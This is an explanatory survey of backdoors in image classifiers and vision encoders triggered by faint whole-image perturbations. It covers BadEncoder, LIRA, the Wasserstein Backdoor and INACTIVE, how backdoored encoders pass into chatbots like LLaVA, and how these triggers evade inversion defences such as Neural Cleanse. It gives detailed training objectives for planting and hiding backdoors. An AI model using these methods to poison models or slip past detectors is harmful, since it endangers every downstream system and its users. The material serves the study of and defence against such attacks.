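# Backdoors triggered by imperceptible whole-image perturbations, and the limits of trigger reverse-engineering

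## What is a backdoor triggered by a faint change to the whole image?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when the input carries a secret mark, called the trigger. In many image backdoors the trigger is easy to see, such as a white square in the corner. Others use a whole-image trigger, which changes all or nearly all of the pixels so slightly that a viewer does not notice. Defenders often try to expose a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger from the suspect model, which is called trigger inversion, but faint whole-image triggers are hard to reconstruct.

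### How one encoder passes a backdoor to many systems

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "no tumour". The picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. The classifier calculates the label from those numbers using internal constants called weights, which training adjusts until the classifier gives the right labels for a set of example images.

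Training a good model from scratch takes a great many images, so most developers download or rent access to an encoder that someone else has trained. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in some versions of CLIP, a widely used encoder from OpenAI). Images with similar content get similar vectors. To sort X-rays, for example, a developer runs labelled X-rays through the encoder and trains a small downstream classifier on the resulting vectors. General-purpose models that other systems build on in this way are called foundation models.

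*Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) compares a foundation model to an operating system, and a flaw in either can affect everything built on it. A backdoored encoder gives any image with the trigger a feature vector close to those of the attacker's target, the class or image that triggered inputs are meant to resemble. The downstream classifier, working as its developer trained it to, then returns the target's label. The attacker doesn't have to change the classifier or its training data, and every other classifier built on the same encoder has the same flaw.

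Chatbots that read images inherit the backdoor too. Liu and Zhang (2025) point out in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* that the developers of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two open models of this type, took a published encoder and left it unchanged while training the rest of the model. With a backdoored encoder, LLaVA described a photograph of a bus as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa, which was the attacker's target. A backdoor prepared for the smaller version of LLaVA worked in the larger one with no further effort.

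The attacker has three aims. Triggered inputs should produce the chosen output, and the attack success rate is the share that do. The model should treat inputs without the trigger as it would without the backdoor, which researchers check by measuring clean accuracy. A triggered image should also look like the original, and Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) add in *UNICORN* that a human viewer should still give it its true label. These aims conflict, since a fainter trigger gives the model less to respond to. In 2024, Liu, Reiter and Gong planted a trigger that changed each pixel value by at most one hundredth of its range, and 83% of triggered images went to the target class. Liu and Zhang later reached about 100% with a somewhat stronger trigger and a method designed for it, while LLaVA's scores on ordinary images fell by 1.4 points on average.

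Most of the triggers just described are universal, meaning that the attacker adds the same fixed pattern to any image. For the others, which are input-dependent, the attacker uses a function that computes a different perturbation for each image, for example by warping it very slightly. Some papers classify faint triggers of either kind as "latent-space" backdoors, a term that has more than one meaning.

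### How small is faint?

Researchers measure the size of a trigger with a norm, a single number that summarises the changes the trigger makes to all the values in an image. Four norms are in common use, and which of two triggers is larger can depend on the norm.

A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). One trigger adds 0.01 to every value. Another turns a black patch of 10×10 pixels white, which changes 300 values by 1 each.

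| Norm | What it measures | 0.01 added everywhere | 10×10 patch, black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 3,072 | 300 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 30.7 | 300 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.55 | 17.3 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.01 | 1 |

The faint trigger is about a tenth the size of the patch in ℓ1 norm, a thirtieth in ℓ2 and a hundredth in ℓ∞, but it changes ten times as many values. A search for triggers that change few pixels is therefore unsuited to finding it.

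The ℓ1 comparison depends on image size, though. *BackdoorIDS*, a 2026 paper on detection, lists a 10×10 white patch as the trigger for BadEncoder, an earlier method of backdooring encoders, and a trigger of 336×336 pixels for Liu and Zhang's attack. An image of that size has 338,688 values. Adding 0.01 to each gives an ℓ1 norm of about 3,387, more than ten times that of the patch, although the ℓ2 norm (5.8) is still smaller and the change is no easier to see.

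For this reason, papers on faint triggers usually state their limit in ℓ∞, requiring that no value change by more than a perturbation bound ε. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers tend to write the bound as a fraction of 255. The 0.01 in the example is about 2.5/255. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of 4/255, and Liu and Zhang use 8/255.

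### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For image backdoors, capabilities vary considerably between attackers.

An attacker who provides pretrained weights has the most freedom to change the model but the least control over how it is used. Liu and Zhang's attacker downloads a clean public encoder, retrains it on 5,000 images of any convenient kind, and republishes it without knowing what anyone will build on it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider whose victims retrain the whole encoder on their own clean data, where the attacker cannot interfere. This attacker has to guess the victims' task well enough to collect a small set of similar images, such as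 public chest X-rays of pneumonia, but the backdoor can stay inactive in the published weights until the victim retrains them.

In Jindal and colleagues' scenario, a company lacks the staff or computers to adapt CLIP to its needs, so it gives its data to a service and pays it to train the model. The service follows the agreed procedure and delivers an accurate model, but also plants a backdoor. In this case the encoder stays exactly as OpenAI published it, so a customer who compared it with the original would find nothing wrong.

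A data poisoner never handles the model. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) let this attacker alter some of the training images and their labels, and later the image shown to the finished model, but not the training process. If an encoder is trained on pictures from the web, the attacker can sometimes succeed just by putting doctored images on pages that the developer's software will collect. Without access to the model, however, the poisoner has less precise control over its features. When Liu and Zhang tried two existing poisoning attacks on CLIP, the triggered feature vectors became only slightly more similar to that of a chosen target image, in most cases by about 0.01 and at most by about 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Both attacks were designed to produce a chosen label, which is easier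 than matching an image's features, but the result still explains why attackers who want close control over the features usually edit the weights.

The defender nearly always has the model's weights and some clean images, but what else they have varies. *UNICORN* assumes a small set of correctly labelled clean images, and its defender tests each label as the possible target. The auditor in *CLIP-Inspector* uses about 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the task and a list of classes the attacker might have chosen, but never sees a triggered image. Someone who has downloaded only an encoder may not have such a list. Liu and Zhang note that detectors that check each class in turn won't work on an encoder, because it outputs feature vectors and has no classes.

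*Mudjacking* starts after the model is in service. A customer notices one misclassified image and sends it to the encoder's provider, along with a correctly classified image of the same class. Unlike the other defenders, the provider then has an image containing the actual trigger, although nobody has marked which part of the image is the trigger.

### Planted triggers and perturbations that anyone can find

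Invisible changes can also fool models that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation that an attacker has computed to make a normal model err. The perturbation usually works only on that image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that fools the model on many images, so its effect looks very much like that of a universal trigger, but the weakness it exploits has a different origin. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that an adversarial attacker must analyse the model to find a feature that sways it, whereas a backdoor attacker introduces the feature during training.

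The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls a universal perturbation a "ghost" backdoor and distinguishes it from a real one in two ways. An attacker can choose any trigger for a real backdoor, whereas a universal perturbation is determined by the model. Backdoor triggers also usually succeed much more often than universal perturbations, especially when the attacker wants one particular output.

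Both distinctions were clearer in 2020 than they are now. Attackers who plant faint triggers no longer choose them freely. Liu and Zhang first compute the pattern that best pushes the unmodified encoder towards the target, which amounts to a universal adversarial perturbation. They then retrain the encoder to respond to it fully. Because the pattern already partly works, they can change the weights less.

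Perturbations against clean models have meanwhile become far more effective. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed one pattern with a bound of 12/255, intended to cause errors of any kind, and tested it on nine CLIP-type encoders that had not been used to compute it. Averaged over eight sets of images, it removed 75.6% of the encoders' accuracy. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, designed a single pattern with a bound of 16/255 that steered commercial chatbots towards a chosen target, even on images the attackers had never used. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 23.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier universal method.

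An attacker who can create a new perturbation for every image may easily fool even a clean encoder. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce such perturbations against ten public encoders. The average share of images classified as the target class ranged from 61% to 100%, depending on which images the attacker trained on and which the downstream classifier handled. The encoders were small and trained on small images, so these figures may not hold for a model like CLIP.

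Planting a backdoor still makes a single fixed pattern more reliable at a low perturbation bound. Liu and Zhang compared a planted trigger with an unplanted universal perturbation at a bound of 8/255, counting a success when the chatbot's caption mentioned the target. On CLIP, the planted trigger succeeded on every image and the unplanted perturbation on 10% to 53%, depending on the dataset. On EVA, a second encoder, the planted trigger succeeded on 98% to 99% of images and the unplanted perturbation on 0% to 3%. The gap is large, but probably somewhat exaggerated, because they adapted the unplanted perturbation from a method for single images, and a purpose-built universal attack might have done better.

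The resemblance makes a defender's work harder. A search through a suspect model may find a faint pattern that controls its output, but the pattern alone does not prove that anyone put it there.

### Uploaded files and photographed objects

An attacker who adds a faint trigger to an image file can set each value exactly, but that control is lost when the image comes from a camera. *Narcissus* (2022) lists the obstacles: the sensor shifts colours and loses pixels, and the object's angle, rotation and background change with every shot. A trigger that moves each value by two or three steps out of 255 is smaller than the difference a passing cloud makes. It also has to cover the whole frame, including whatever is behind the object, so the *Narcissus* attack used a smaller physical trigger, a square of 8×8 pixels. Visible patches are also affected. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor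 Attack in the Physical World*, showed that attacks with a fixed trigger become far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differs from that used in training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether triggers survive printing in 2023 by photographing printed copies of triggered pictures. On pictures of dogs, SSBA, an attack that computes a hidden perturbation for each image, never worked, while a faint sinusoidal pattern worked 10% of the time and a faint blended image 26%. A small digital patch also never worked, so faintness was not the only reason triggers failed. WaNet, which bends the image slightly, reached 76%, but that model also misclassified two thirds of the clean reprints, so its score is hard to interpret. The samples were small, apparently 42 photographs of dogs and 30 in a parallel test on food. In a face-matching task, similar treatment did much less damage,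 with SSBA falling only from 89% to 78%. Faint triggers can therefore survive printing, but not reliably enough for an attacker to depend on them.

Real objects set off backdoors more reliably. In the same study, a real red flower in the scene worked in 65% to 89% of photographs, depending on how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned, and a paper chessboard stuck to people's faces worked 69% of the time. The faint triggers had no equivalent of the chessboard test because they can't be stuck to a face. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found that everyday items generally worked but earrings did not. Research on physical attacks has kept moving towards triggers a camera can pick up, and *FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, gives the fragility of pixel-level triggers as the reason.

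One invisible trigger works in photographs of real scenes because the camera itself adds it. In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (2023), the trigger is the fingerprint that one particular camera leaves in its pictures, and the model labels photographs from other cameras correctly. The attacker must therefore take the picture with that camera, and cannot add the trigger to a scene that someone else's camera is recording.

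Whole-image triggers are therefore mainly a danger where a model accepts image files. In *Mudjacking*, customers send images to a cloud service and get feature vectors back. Anyone who can submit an image to such a service, or to a chatbot that takes uploads, can set every pixel beforehand. The file still has to arrive mostly intact, because Wang, Chen and colleagues found that several invisible triggers are sensitive to blur, compression and noise. A service may introduce these just by resizing or re-saving the image.

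## What does "latent-space" mean in these attacks?

Researchers have used the name "latent" or "latent-space" backdoor for three kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker hides the backdoor in latent space by making the feature vectors of triggered images hard to distinguish from those of clean images. In the second, "latent" means dormant. The attacker plants an incomplete backdoor in a model, and whoever adapts the model unknowingly completes it. In the third, the attacker targets an encoder so that it maps triggered images to a particular feature vector, and may not care whether that vector looks suspicious.

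The best-known attack that hides in latent space, the Wasserstein Backdoor, extends an earlier attack called LIRA.

### LIRA trains the trigger and the classifier together

Most earlier attackers chose a trigger first and then trained a model to respond to it. In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) trained the trigger and the model together. Their attacker controls the whole training process and delivers a finished classifier. A second neural network, the trigger function, computes a perturbation g(x) for each image x, and adding it gives the triggered image T(x) = x + g(x). No value in g(x) may exceed the perturbation bound ε, which is 0.005 here, or a little more than one step on the 255-step pixel scale.

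The classifier f has to give clean images their true label y and triggered images the attacker's label t. Training therefore minimises, over all the training images,

a · L(f(x), y) + b · L(f(T(x)), t)

where L is a penalty that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the label it is supposed to give, and a and b set the relative importance of the two tasks. The trigger function is trained only on the second task. It minimises L(f(T(x)), t) while staying within the bound.

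The attacker alternates between updating the trigger function and updating the classifier. The first update finds perturbations that the current classifier already partly responds to, and the second strengthens that response. Later, the attacker freezes the trigger function and trains only the classifier, because the alternating scheme left clean accuracy too low on anything harder than handwritten digits.

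To test whether people could see the trigger, Doan and colleagues explained the attack to 40 volunteers and showed them 50 pictures of traffic signs, half of them altered. The volunteers misjudged 50.4% of the pictures, about what guessing would give. The error rate for WaNet, the image-bending attack, was 28%.

### What the Wasserstein Backdoor adds

A triggered image that looks clean to a person may still stand out inside the model. A classifier's second-to-last layer produces a feature vector, which the final layer turns into a score for each class. The latent space is the space of these feature vectors. Defenders had noticed that triggered images classified as trucks, for example, often form a cluster in this space, separate from images of real trucks.

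Doan, Lao and Li, in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021), tried to merge the clusters. They kept LIRA's objective for the classifier, used a bound of 0.01, and added one term to the objective for the trigger function, which now minimises

L(f(T(x)), t) + R(F_clean, F_triggered)

The first term still pushes triggered images towards the attacker's label. The new term, R, is a distance between F_clean, the feature vectors of the clean training images, and F_triggered, the feature vectors of the same images after the trigger function has altered them.

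R is a version of the sliced Wasserstein distance. A Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one collection would have to move to coincide with those in another. When each point is a single number, the distance is the square root of the average squared gap between numbers in the same position after both lists are sorted. Suppose three clean images have the values 0, 1 and 5, and their triggered versions have 6, 1 and 2. Sorting gives 0, 1, 5 and 1, 2, 6. Every gap is 1, so the distance is 1. The first image's value changed from 0 to 6, but the calculation ignores which image each value came from. If the triggered values had been 5, 0 and 1, the distance would have been zero even though every image's value had changed.

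Vectors of 512 numbers, the size used in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, have no such order. The sliced distance therefore reduces each vector to one number, a weighted sum of its entries, and compares the resulting lists as above. It does this for many sets of weights, called slices, and combines the results. The usual method draws thousands of slices at random. Doan, Lao and Li instead used the weights of the classifier's final layer, one set per class, so a ten-class problem needs only ten slices. This was faster and gave steadier estimates.

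The shortcut's ten slices leave most directions in a 512-dimensional space unchecked, and the two collections could differ in any of those without increasing R. The proof in the paper's supplement that the distance is zero only if the collections have the same distribution therefore cannot hold in general. A detector that uses other directions might still separate them.

The formula also pools all the classes, which limits how closely the triggered and clean vectors can match when the attacker has one target class. Clean CIFAR-10 images are spread evenly over ten classes. If the triggered vectors had exactly the same distribution, the classifier would put only a tenth of them in the target class and the attack would fail. A full match is possible in the "all-to-all" version of the attack, where the trigger moves each image to the next class on the list, because the images remain evenly spread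 over the classes. To check the outcome, the researchers used a comparison closer to what a detector does. They took the images that the classifier had put in one class and measured how far the triggered ones lay from the clean ones.

### How well the two attacks worked

Both papers used the same four datasets. In the table, clean accuracy is for the models with one target.

| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | Success, one target | Success, all-to-all |
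|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LIRA | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | Wasserstein | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | LIRA | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| | Wasserstein | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) | LIRA | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| | Wasserstein | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs, 200 classes) | LIRA | 58% | 100% | 59% |
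| | Wasserstein | 57% | 99% | 58% |

To give the label after the true one, as an all-to-all attack requires, a classifier has to recognise what is in the picture. The Tiny ImageNet classifiers labelled only 58% of clean images correctly, so their low all-to-all figures don't mean that the backdoor was weak.

The Wasserstein Backdoor thus lost very little attack success. In the supplement, Doan, Lao and Li measure the distance between triggered and clean images in the same predicted class. On CIFAR-10 with one target, this distance was 0.261 for LIRA and 0.084 for the Wasserstein Backdoor, compared with 0.027 between two random sets of clean images. Across the supplement's four comparisons, the Wasserstein Backdoor brought triggered images 3 to 40 times closer to clean ones than LIRA did, but they were still 3 to 5 times as far from clean images as clean images were from each other.

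This was enough to defeat a simple clustering test, on which a score of 1 means perfect separation of triggered from clean vectors and a score near 0 means separation no better than chance. The test scored at least 0.979 on BadNets, a standard attack with a visible patch, and at most 0.101 on the Wasserstein Backdoor. But evading a single latent-space test is weak evidence that the vectors are close. In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) reported that another latent-space detector, Spectral Signature, also failed to separate LIRA's triggered images from clean ones, although the later measurements showed that the two were far apart.

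Both papers also tested their attacks against Neural Cleanse. This trigger-inversion defence searches for an abnormally small pattern that makes the model assign images to one class, and it counts an anomaly index above 2 as a detection. (The LIRA paper states this rule in reverse.) Both attacks evaded detection, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 both scored lower than models with no backdoor. The papers show the scores only as bar charts, and the Wasserstein supplement gives no numbers either. LIRA and WaNet evaded Neural Cleanse without any latent matching, so the matching cannot be the main reason it failed. A more likely reason is that it searches for small patches, and these triggers cover the whole image.

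A later test by other researchers was less favourable to the attack. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used K-ARM, an improved form of Neural Cleanse, to separate 200 models with the Wasserstein Backdoor from 200 clean ones on each of four datasets. K-ARM classified 75% to 82% of the models correctly, compared with at least 95% for BadNets and 50% for guessing. Two detectors that examine latent space did worse, at 56% to 70%, though both exceeded 90% on BadNets. Latent matching therefore helped against the defences it was designed for, but a better trigger search still detected many of the backdoored models.

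However, the triggers in that test were much stronger than the original ones. Their average ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10 was 2.86, while a bound of 0.01 allows at most 0.55 for CIFAR-10 images. K-ARM might well do worse against the original triggers.

Tang and colleagues also found that the attack depends heavily on how many triggered images the model sees in training. With 500 triggered images added to a class of 5,000, it succeeded 83% of the time. With 25, it succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 39% for BadNets. They suggest that bringing the features closer together makes the trigger harder to learn. Needing many triggered images matters little to an attacker who runs the training, as Doan, Lao and Li assume, but it is a serious problem for one who can only slip a few images into someone else's data.

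### One pattern, or a different one for each image?

The triggers in LIRA and the Wasserstein Backdoor depend on the input image, so the attacker's secret is the function that generates them. A defender who recovered the exact perturbation for a photograph of a dog would have only one output of that function, which might or might not work on a photograph of a ship. Neither paper reports trying one image's perturbation on another, so it isn't clear how much the patterns have in common.

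Most trigger inversion methods look for one pattern that works on many images, but the attacker here never made one. The search may still find a surrogate trigger, but there is no single original pattern to compare it with pixel by pixel, so the useful test is whether it activates the backdoor. In the all-to-all version, the search may not find even a surrogate, because the trigger sends only the images of one class to any given label, and a pattern that sends all images to that label may not exist.

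A related attack, *DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), does have a single pattern to recover, because it learns one universal perturbation, limited in ℓ2 norm. Like Doan, Lao and Li's attack, it matches features, but it compares each image with its own triggered copy, using small extra classifiers attached to the model's inner layers, and trains the main classifier, not the trigger, to reduce the difference. On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DEFEAT succeeded on 98.8% to nearly 100% of triggered images. Clean accuracy was at most 2.2 percentage points below that of a clean model.

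Neural Cleanse also missed DEFEAT, with an anomaly index below 2 on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the index was about 3.84 for BadNets and 2.27 for a pattern of sinusoidal stripes, and the reconstructed triggers roughly resembled the real ones. The reconstruction for DEFEAT had no obvious structure and looked much like the one from a clean model. The search can therefore miss a universal trigger, even though such a trigger gives the defender something definite to look for.

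Latent matching can also be used without a whole-image trigger. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong et al., 2022) combines it with a trigger that changes fewer than 1% of the pixels.

### A backdoor that the victim completes

The "latent backdoor" in *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) is dormant, and its trigger is a visible square covering 4% of the image. It exploits transfer learning, in which a developer builds a "student" model by copying most of the layers of an existing "teacher" model, leaving them unchanged, and training only the last one or few layers on a new task.

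Suppose the attacker expects a company to build a face-recognition system that includes a particular employee. The attacker takes a teacher that recognises celebrities, retrains it with photographs of the employee as an extra class, and computes the pattern inside the square that best imitates the employee's features at a chosen inner layer. Further training makes that layer respond to any face with the square almost as it does to the employee's own face. The attacker then restores the teacher's original final layer and publishes the model. Because that final layer has no class for the employee, a defender who checks the model class by class cannot find the target. When the company adds that class, its own training connects the planted features to the employee's name.

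The attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered images in a test with digits and on all of them in tests with traffic signs, faces and irises. The student models' accuracy on clean images was about normal except for faces, where it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%. With only one picture of the target, average success ranged from 47% for digits to 92% for faces. The attack relies on the victim leaving the poisoned layers unchanged, and of the four defences Yao and colleagues tried, only retraining more of the layers disrupted it.

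Tang and colleagues put this attack and the Wasserstein Backdoor in the same category. Both attacks move the features of triggered images towards those of clean images, but Yao and colleagues did this to make the backdoor survive transfer learning, while Doan, Lao and Li did it to hide the backdoor from detectors. Testing one attack therefore provides little evidence about the other.

### Steering an encoder

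An attack on an encoder only needs to give triggered images feature vectors close to the target's. Liu and colleagues' definition in *Mudjacking* covers both white-square triggers and faint whole-image triggers, and it doesn't require the vectors of triggered images to blend in with those of clean images.

Later tests on foundation models sometimes keep the whole-image perturbation from the work on classifiers but leave out the latent matching. Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 when they planted a faint trigger to test their repair method, although they used the "latent" name for it. Success in such a test shows that a defence can handle a faint trigger, but not that it can handle features trained to escape detection. The features in these tests may even be easier to detect than usual. Liu and Zhang's 2025 attack, for example, pulls every triggered image towards the vector of a single target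 picture, so the triggered vectors cluster together instead of spreading among the clean ones.

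## How is such a backdoor put into a pretrained encoder?

An attacker usually starts with a clean encoder and retrains it so that triggered images get feature vectors close to the target's, while all other images keep roughly the vectors they had. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced the method that later attacks build on, using a white square as the trigger. A faint trigger is harder to plant this way, apparently because pretraining makes an encoder give an image nearly the same vector after many kinds of small change.

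### Learning from altered copies

In self-supervised pretraining, an encoder learns from unlabelled images. SimCLR, a widely used method from Google, makes two altered copies of each image through data augmentation, which includes random cropping, colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. Training then makes the encoder's vectors for the two copies more similar to each other and less similar to those of other images.

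Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For two copies i and j of the same image, SimCLR minimises

−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two copies' vectors, the sum runs over every other copy k in the current batch (including j), and τ is a constant that sets how much the most similar copies dominate the sum. The penalty is small only if i is much more similar to j than to anything else. A photograph of a dog and a grey, off-centre crop of it therefore end up with similar vectors.

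CLIP instead learns from captions. It was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text to match the vector of each image with the vector of its text.

### The three terms of BadEncoder

The attacker in *BadEncoder* is either the encoder's provider or someone who downloads a clean encoder and republishes it. Besides the encoder, the attacker needs a shadow dataset of unlabelled images, which stand in for the images users will later submit, and one or more reference images of the target class, such as a photograph of a stop sign from the web. The attacker never sees the downstream classifier or its training data.

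Let f be the clean encoder and f′ the copy that the attacker retrains. For a shadow image x, its triggered version T(x) and a reference image r, retraining minimises a weighted sum of three terms, each averaged over the images:

- L0 = −s(f′(T(x)), f′(r))
- L1 = −s(f′(r), f(r))
- L2 = −s(f′(x), f(x))

Because of the minus signs, making a term smaller makes its two vectors more alike. L0 pulls the vectors of triggered images towards the reference image's vector. L1 keeps the reference image's vector where the clean encoder put it, and L2 does the same for ordinary images.

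Together, the three terms cause a classifier trained only on clean data to inherit the backdoor. Suppose the reference image shows a truck. L2 keeps the vectors of the developer's clean training images nearly unchanged, and the classifier learns which region of the latent space belongs to trucks. L1 keeps the reference image in that region, and L0 places a triggered photograph of a cat next to it, so the classifier labels the cat "truck". More clean training data doesn't correct this, because none of it contains the trigger.

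If this account is right, the attack should fail whenever the classifier mislabels the reference image. Jia and colleagues tested three pictures of trucks from the web. The classifier recognised one, and with that reference the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. It mislabelled the other two, and the success rates were 11.6% and 0.2%. Using all three together raised the success rate to 99.2%, so an attacker who can't test the victim's classifier can collect several pictures.

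Leaving out one term at a time gave a similar picture. These figures are for an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Term left out | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| L0 (triggered images to reference) | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| L1 (reference stays in place) | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| L2 (clean images stay in place) | 50.1% | 9.1% |

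Without L2, the classifier fails and mislabels even the reference image, so the attack fails too. With all three terms, clean accuracy was as good as with the original encoder (76.1%).

The shadow dataset can be very different from the encoder's original training data. With 10,000 photographs of food, the attack succeeded on 98% of STL-10 images and 93% of traffic signs, but only 85% of house numbers. It also worked on CLIP, with at least 99.3% success on three tasks, including with a "zero-shot" classifier, which needs no training. This kind of classifier compares an image's vector with the vectors of phrases like "a photo of a truck" and picks the closest.

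### Invisible triggers that stop working

BadEncoder's trigger, a white square, is easy to see. Jia and colleagues noted that an attacker could optimise the trigger together with the encoder, but left that for later work. The obvious first step was to keep BadEncoder's method and replace the square with an invisible trigger that already worked on classifiers.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that planting imperceptible triggers in encoders with BadEncoder's method mostly fails. One of the triggers tested was from *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which bends an image by shifting its pixels along a smooth, fixed pattern. *WaNet* had reported success rates of at least 98.8% on four datasets with classifiers trained to respond to this trigger. In the encoders, its success rate averaged 10.9% over six combinations of pretraining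 and downstream data, about what chance would give.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to augmentation. If pretraining has made an encoder give the same vector to an image before and after a slight colour change, a trigger that is itself a slight colour change won't alter the vector. They state this argument as a theorem about an idealised encoder.

An encoder f is perfectly trained if s(f(A(x)), f(B(x))) = 1 for every image x and every two augmentations A and B in the set used for pretraining. By the theorem, nobody can use a trigger function T from this set to inject a backdoor into such an encoder.

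If the trigger T is one of the augmentations, then the encoder f gives T(x) the same vector as every other augmented copy of the image x. But a backdoor requires f to give T(x) a vector near the target's. If both held, every augmented copy of every image would have a vector near the target's, and the encoder would be useless.

The result is close to a restatement of its assumption, and several things limit how far it carries to real encoders.

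The attacker retrains the encoder. The theorem rules out an encoder that is both perfectly trained and backdoored with such a trigger, but the attacker doesn't need the encoder to stay perfectly trained, and none of BadEncoder's three loss terms requires it to. At most, the theorem suggests that retraining has to undo something the encoder learned in pretraining.

No real encoder meets the theorem's condition for every possible image, and SimCLR doesn't directly optimize for it. According to Jia and colleagues, SimCLR compares the outputs of a small extra network attached to the encoder, so two copies of an image can match there even if their feature vectors differ. CLIP's training, which matches images with captions, is even further from the condition.

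WaNet's bending isn't among the listed augmentations either, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a real encoder learns a looser version of the set, which includes most slight, invisible changes. They tested this conjecture by training a SimCLR encoder to tell WaNet-triggered images from augmented ones. The encoder did this poorly, and a two-dimensional map of the feature vectors showed the two kinds of image heavily mixed. The paper gives no accuracy for this test, and flattening hundreds of dimensions into two can hide a real separation. Later maps are more persuasive because they follow the attempt to plant the backdoor, and WaNet's triggered images were still mixed with clean ones at the end.

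The conjecture can't hold for every faint change, because universal attacks on CLIP-type models show that clean encoders respond strongly to some perturbations computed for that purpose. Augmentation alone also doesn't explain the varying results for other triggers. Zhang and colleagues used BadEncoder's method to plant CTRL, a faint trigger designed for poisoning an encoder's training images, in the same clean encoder for two different targets. It succeeded on 98% of traffic signs but only 17% of STL-10 photographs. The augmentations were identical both times, so the choice of target must also matter.

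### INACTIVE trains a trigger to stand apart from augmentations

Zhang and colleagues propose INACTIVE, an attack whose trigger depends on the input. As in LIRA, training alternates between the trigger function and the model, which here is an encoder. The encoder is trained on the three terms of BadEncoder's objective, and the trigger function has three separate objectives.

The first group of terms separates triggered images from augmented ones. Since the augmentations mostly change colour, these terms reward differences in hue, saturation and brightness between the two. The second group aligns features using BadEncoder's L0, which here shapes the trigger as well as the encoder. The third group is for stealth. Separation alone would favour garish colours, so these terms reward similarity to the original image, both in its pixels and in the features that neural networks extract from it.

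Removing these parts one at a time shows how much each contributes. The figures are attack success rates for an encoder pretrained on STL-10:

| Version of INACTIVE | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Trigger not trained for separation | 67.8% | 52.3% | 62.6% |
| Trigger not trained for alignment | 10.2% | 7.5% | 23.4% |
| Trigger function not trained beforehand | 75.3% | 73.3% | 13.9% |

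Separation helps, but a trigger trained only for alignment still worked more than half the time, while one trained only for separation hardly worked at all. WaNet's pattern is fixed in advance and isn't aligned with any target, which may explain more of its failure than its resemblance to augmentations does. Separation also helps the attack withstand noise. Under Poisson noise, which imitates the grain of a camera sensor, the complete attack's success rate stayed near 100%, while the rate without separation ranged from 12% to 61%.

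### Two measures of how much an image has changed

INACTIVE sets no perturbation bound ε. It controls visibility through image-quality measures, two of which also appear in its headline results.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to all the values in an image. With values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log10(1 / mean squared error)

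in decibels (dB), and higher means a smaller change. Adding 0.01 to every value gives a mean squared error of 0.0001 and a PSNR of 40 dB. Turning a black 10×10 patch white in a 32×32 image gives about 10 dB. For images of a given size, PSNR carries the same information as the ℓ2 norm. It therefore doesn't reveal how the change is distributed. On a 32×32 colour image, 40 dB could mean 0.01 everywhere or a change of 0.55 to a single value.

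PSNR compares values position by position, so it gives a low score to a picture whose contents have only shifted. This may be why WaNet scored 14.4 dB in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, almost the same as BadEncoder's white square at 14.2 dB. But viewers in Nguyen and Tran's test misjudged nearly four times as many images for WaNet as for a patch.

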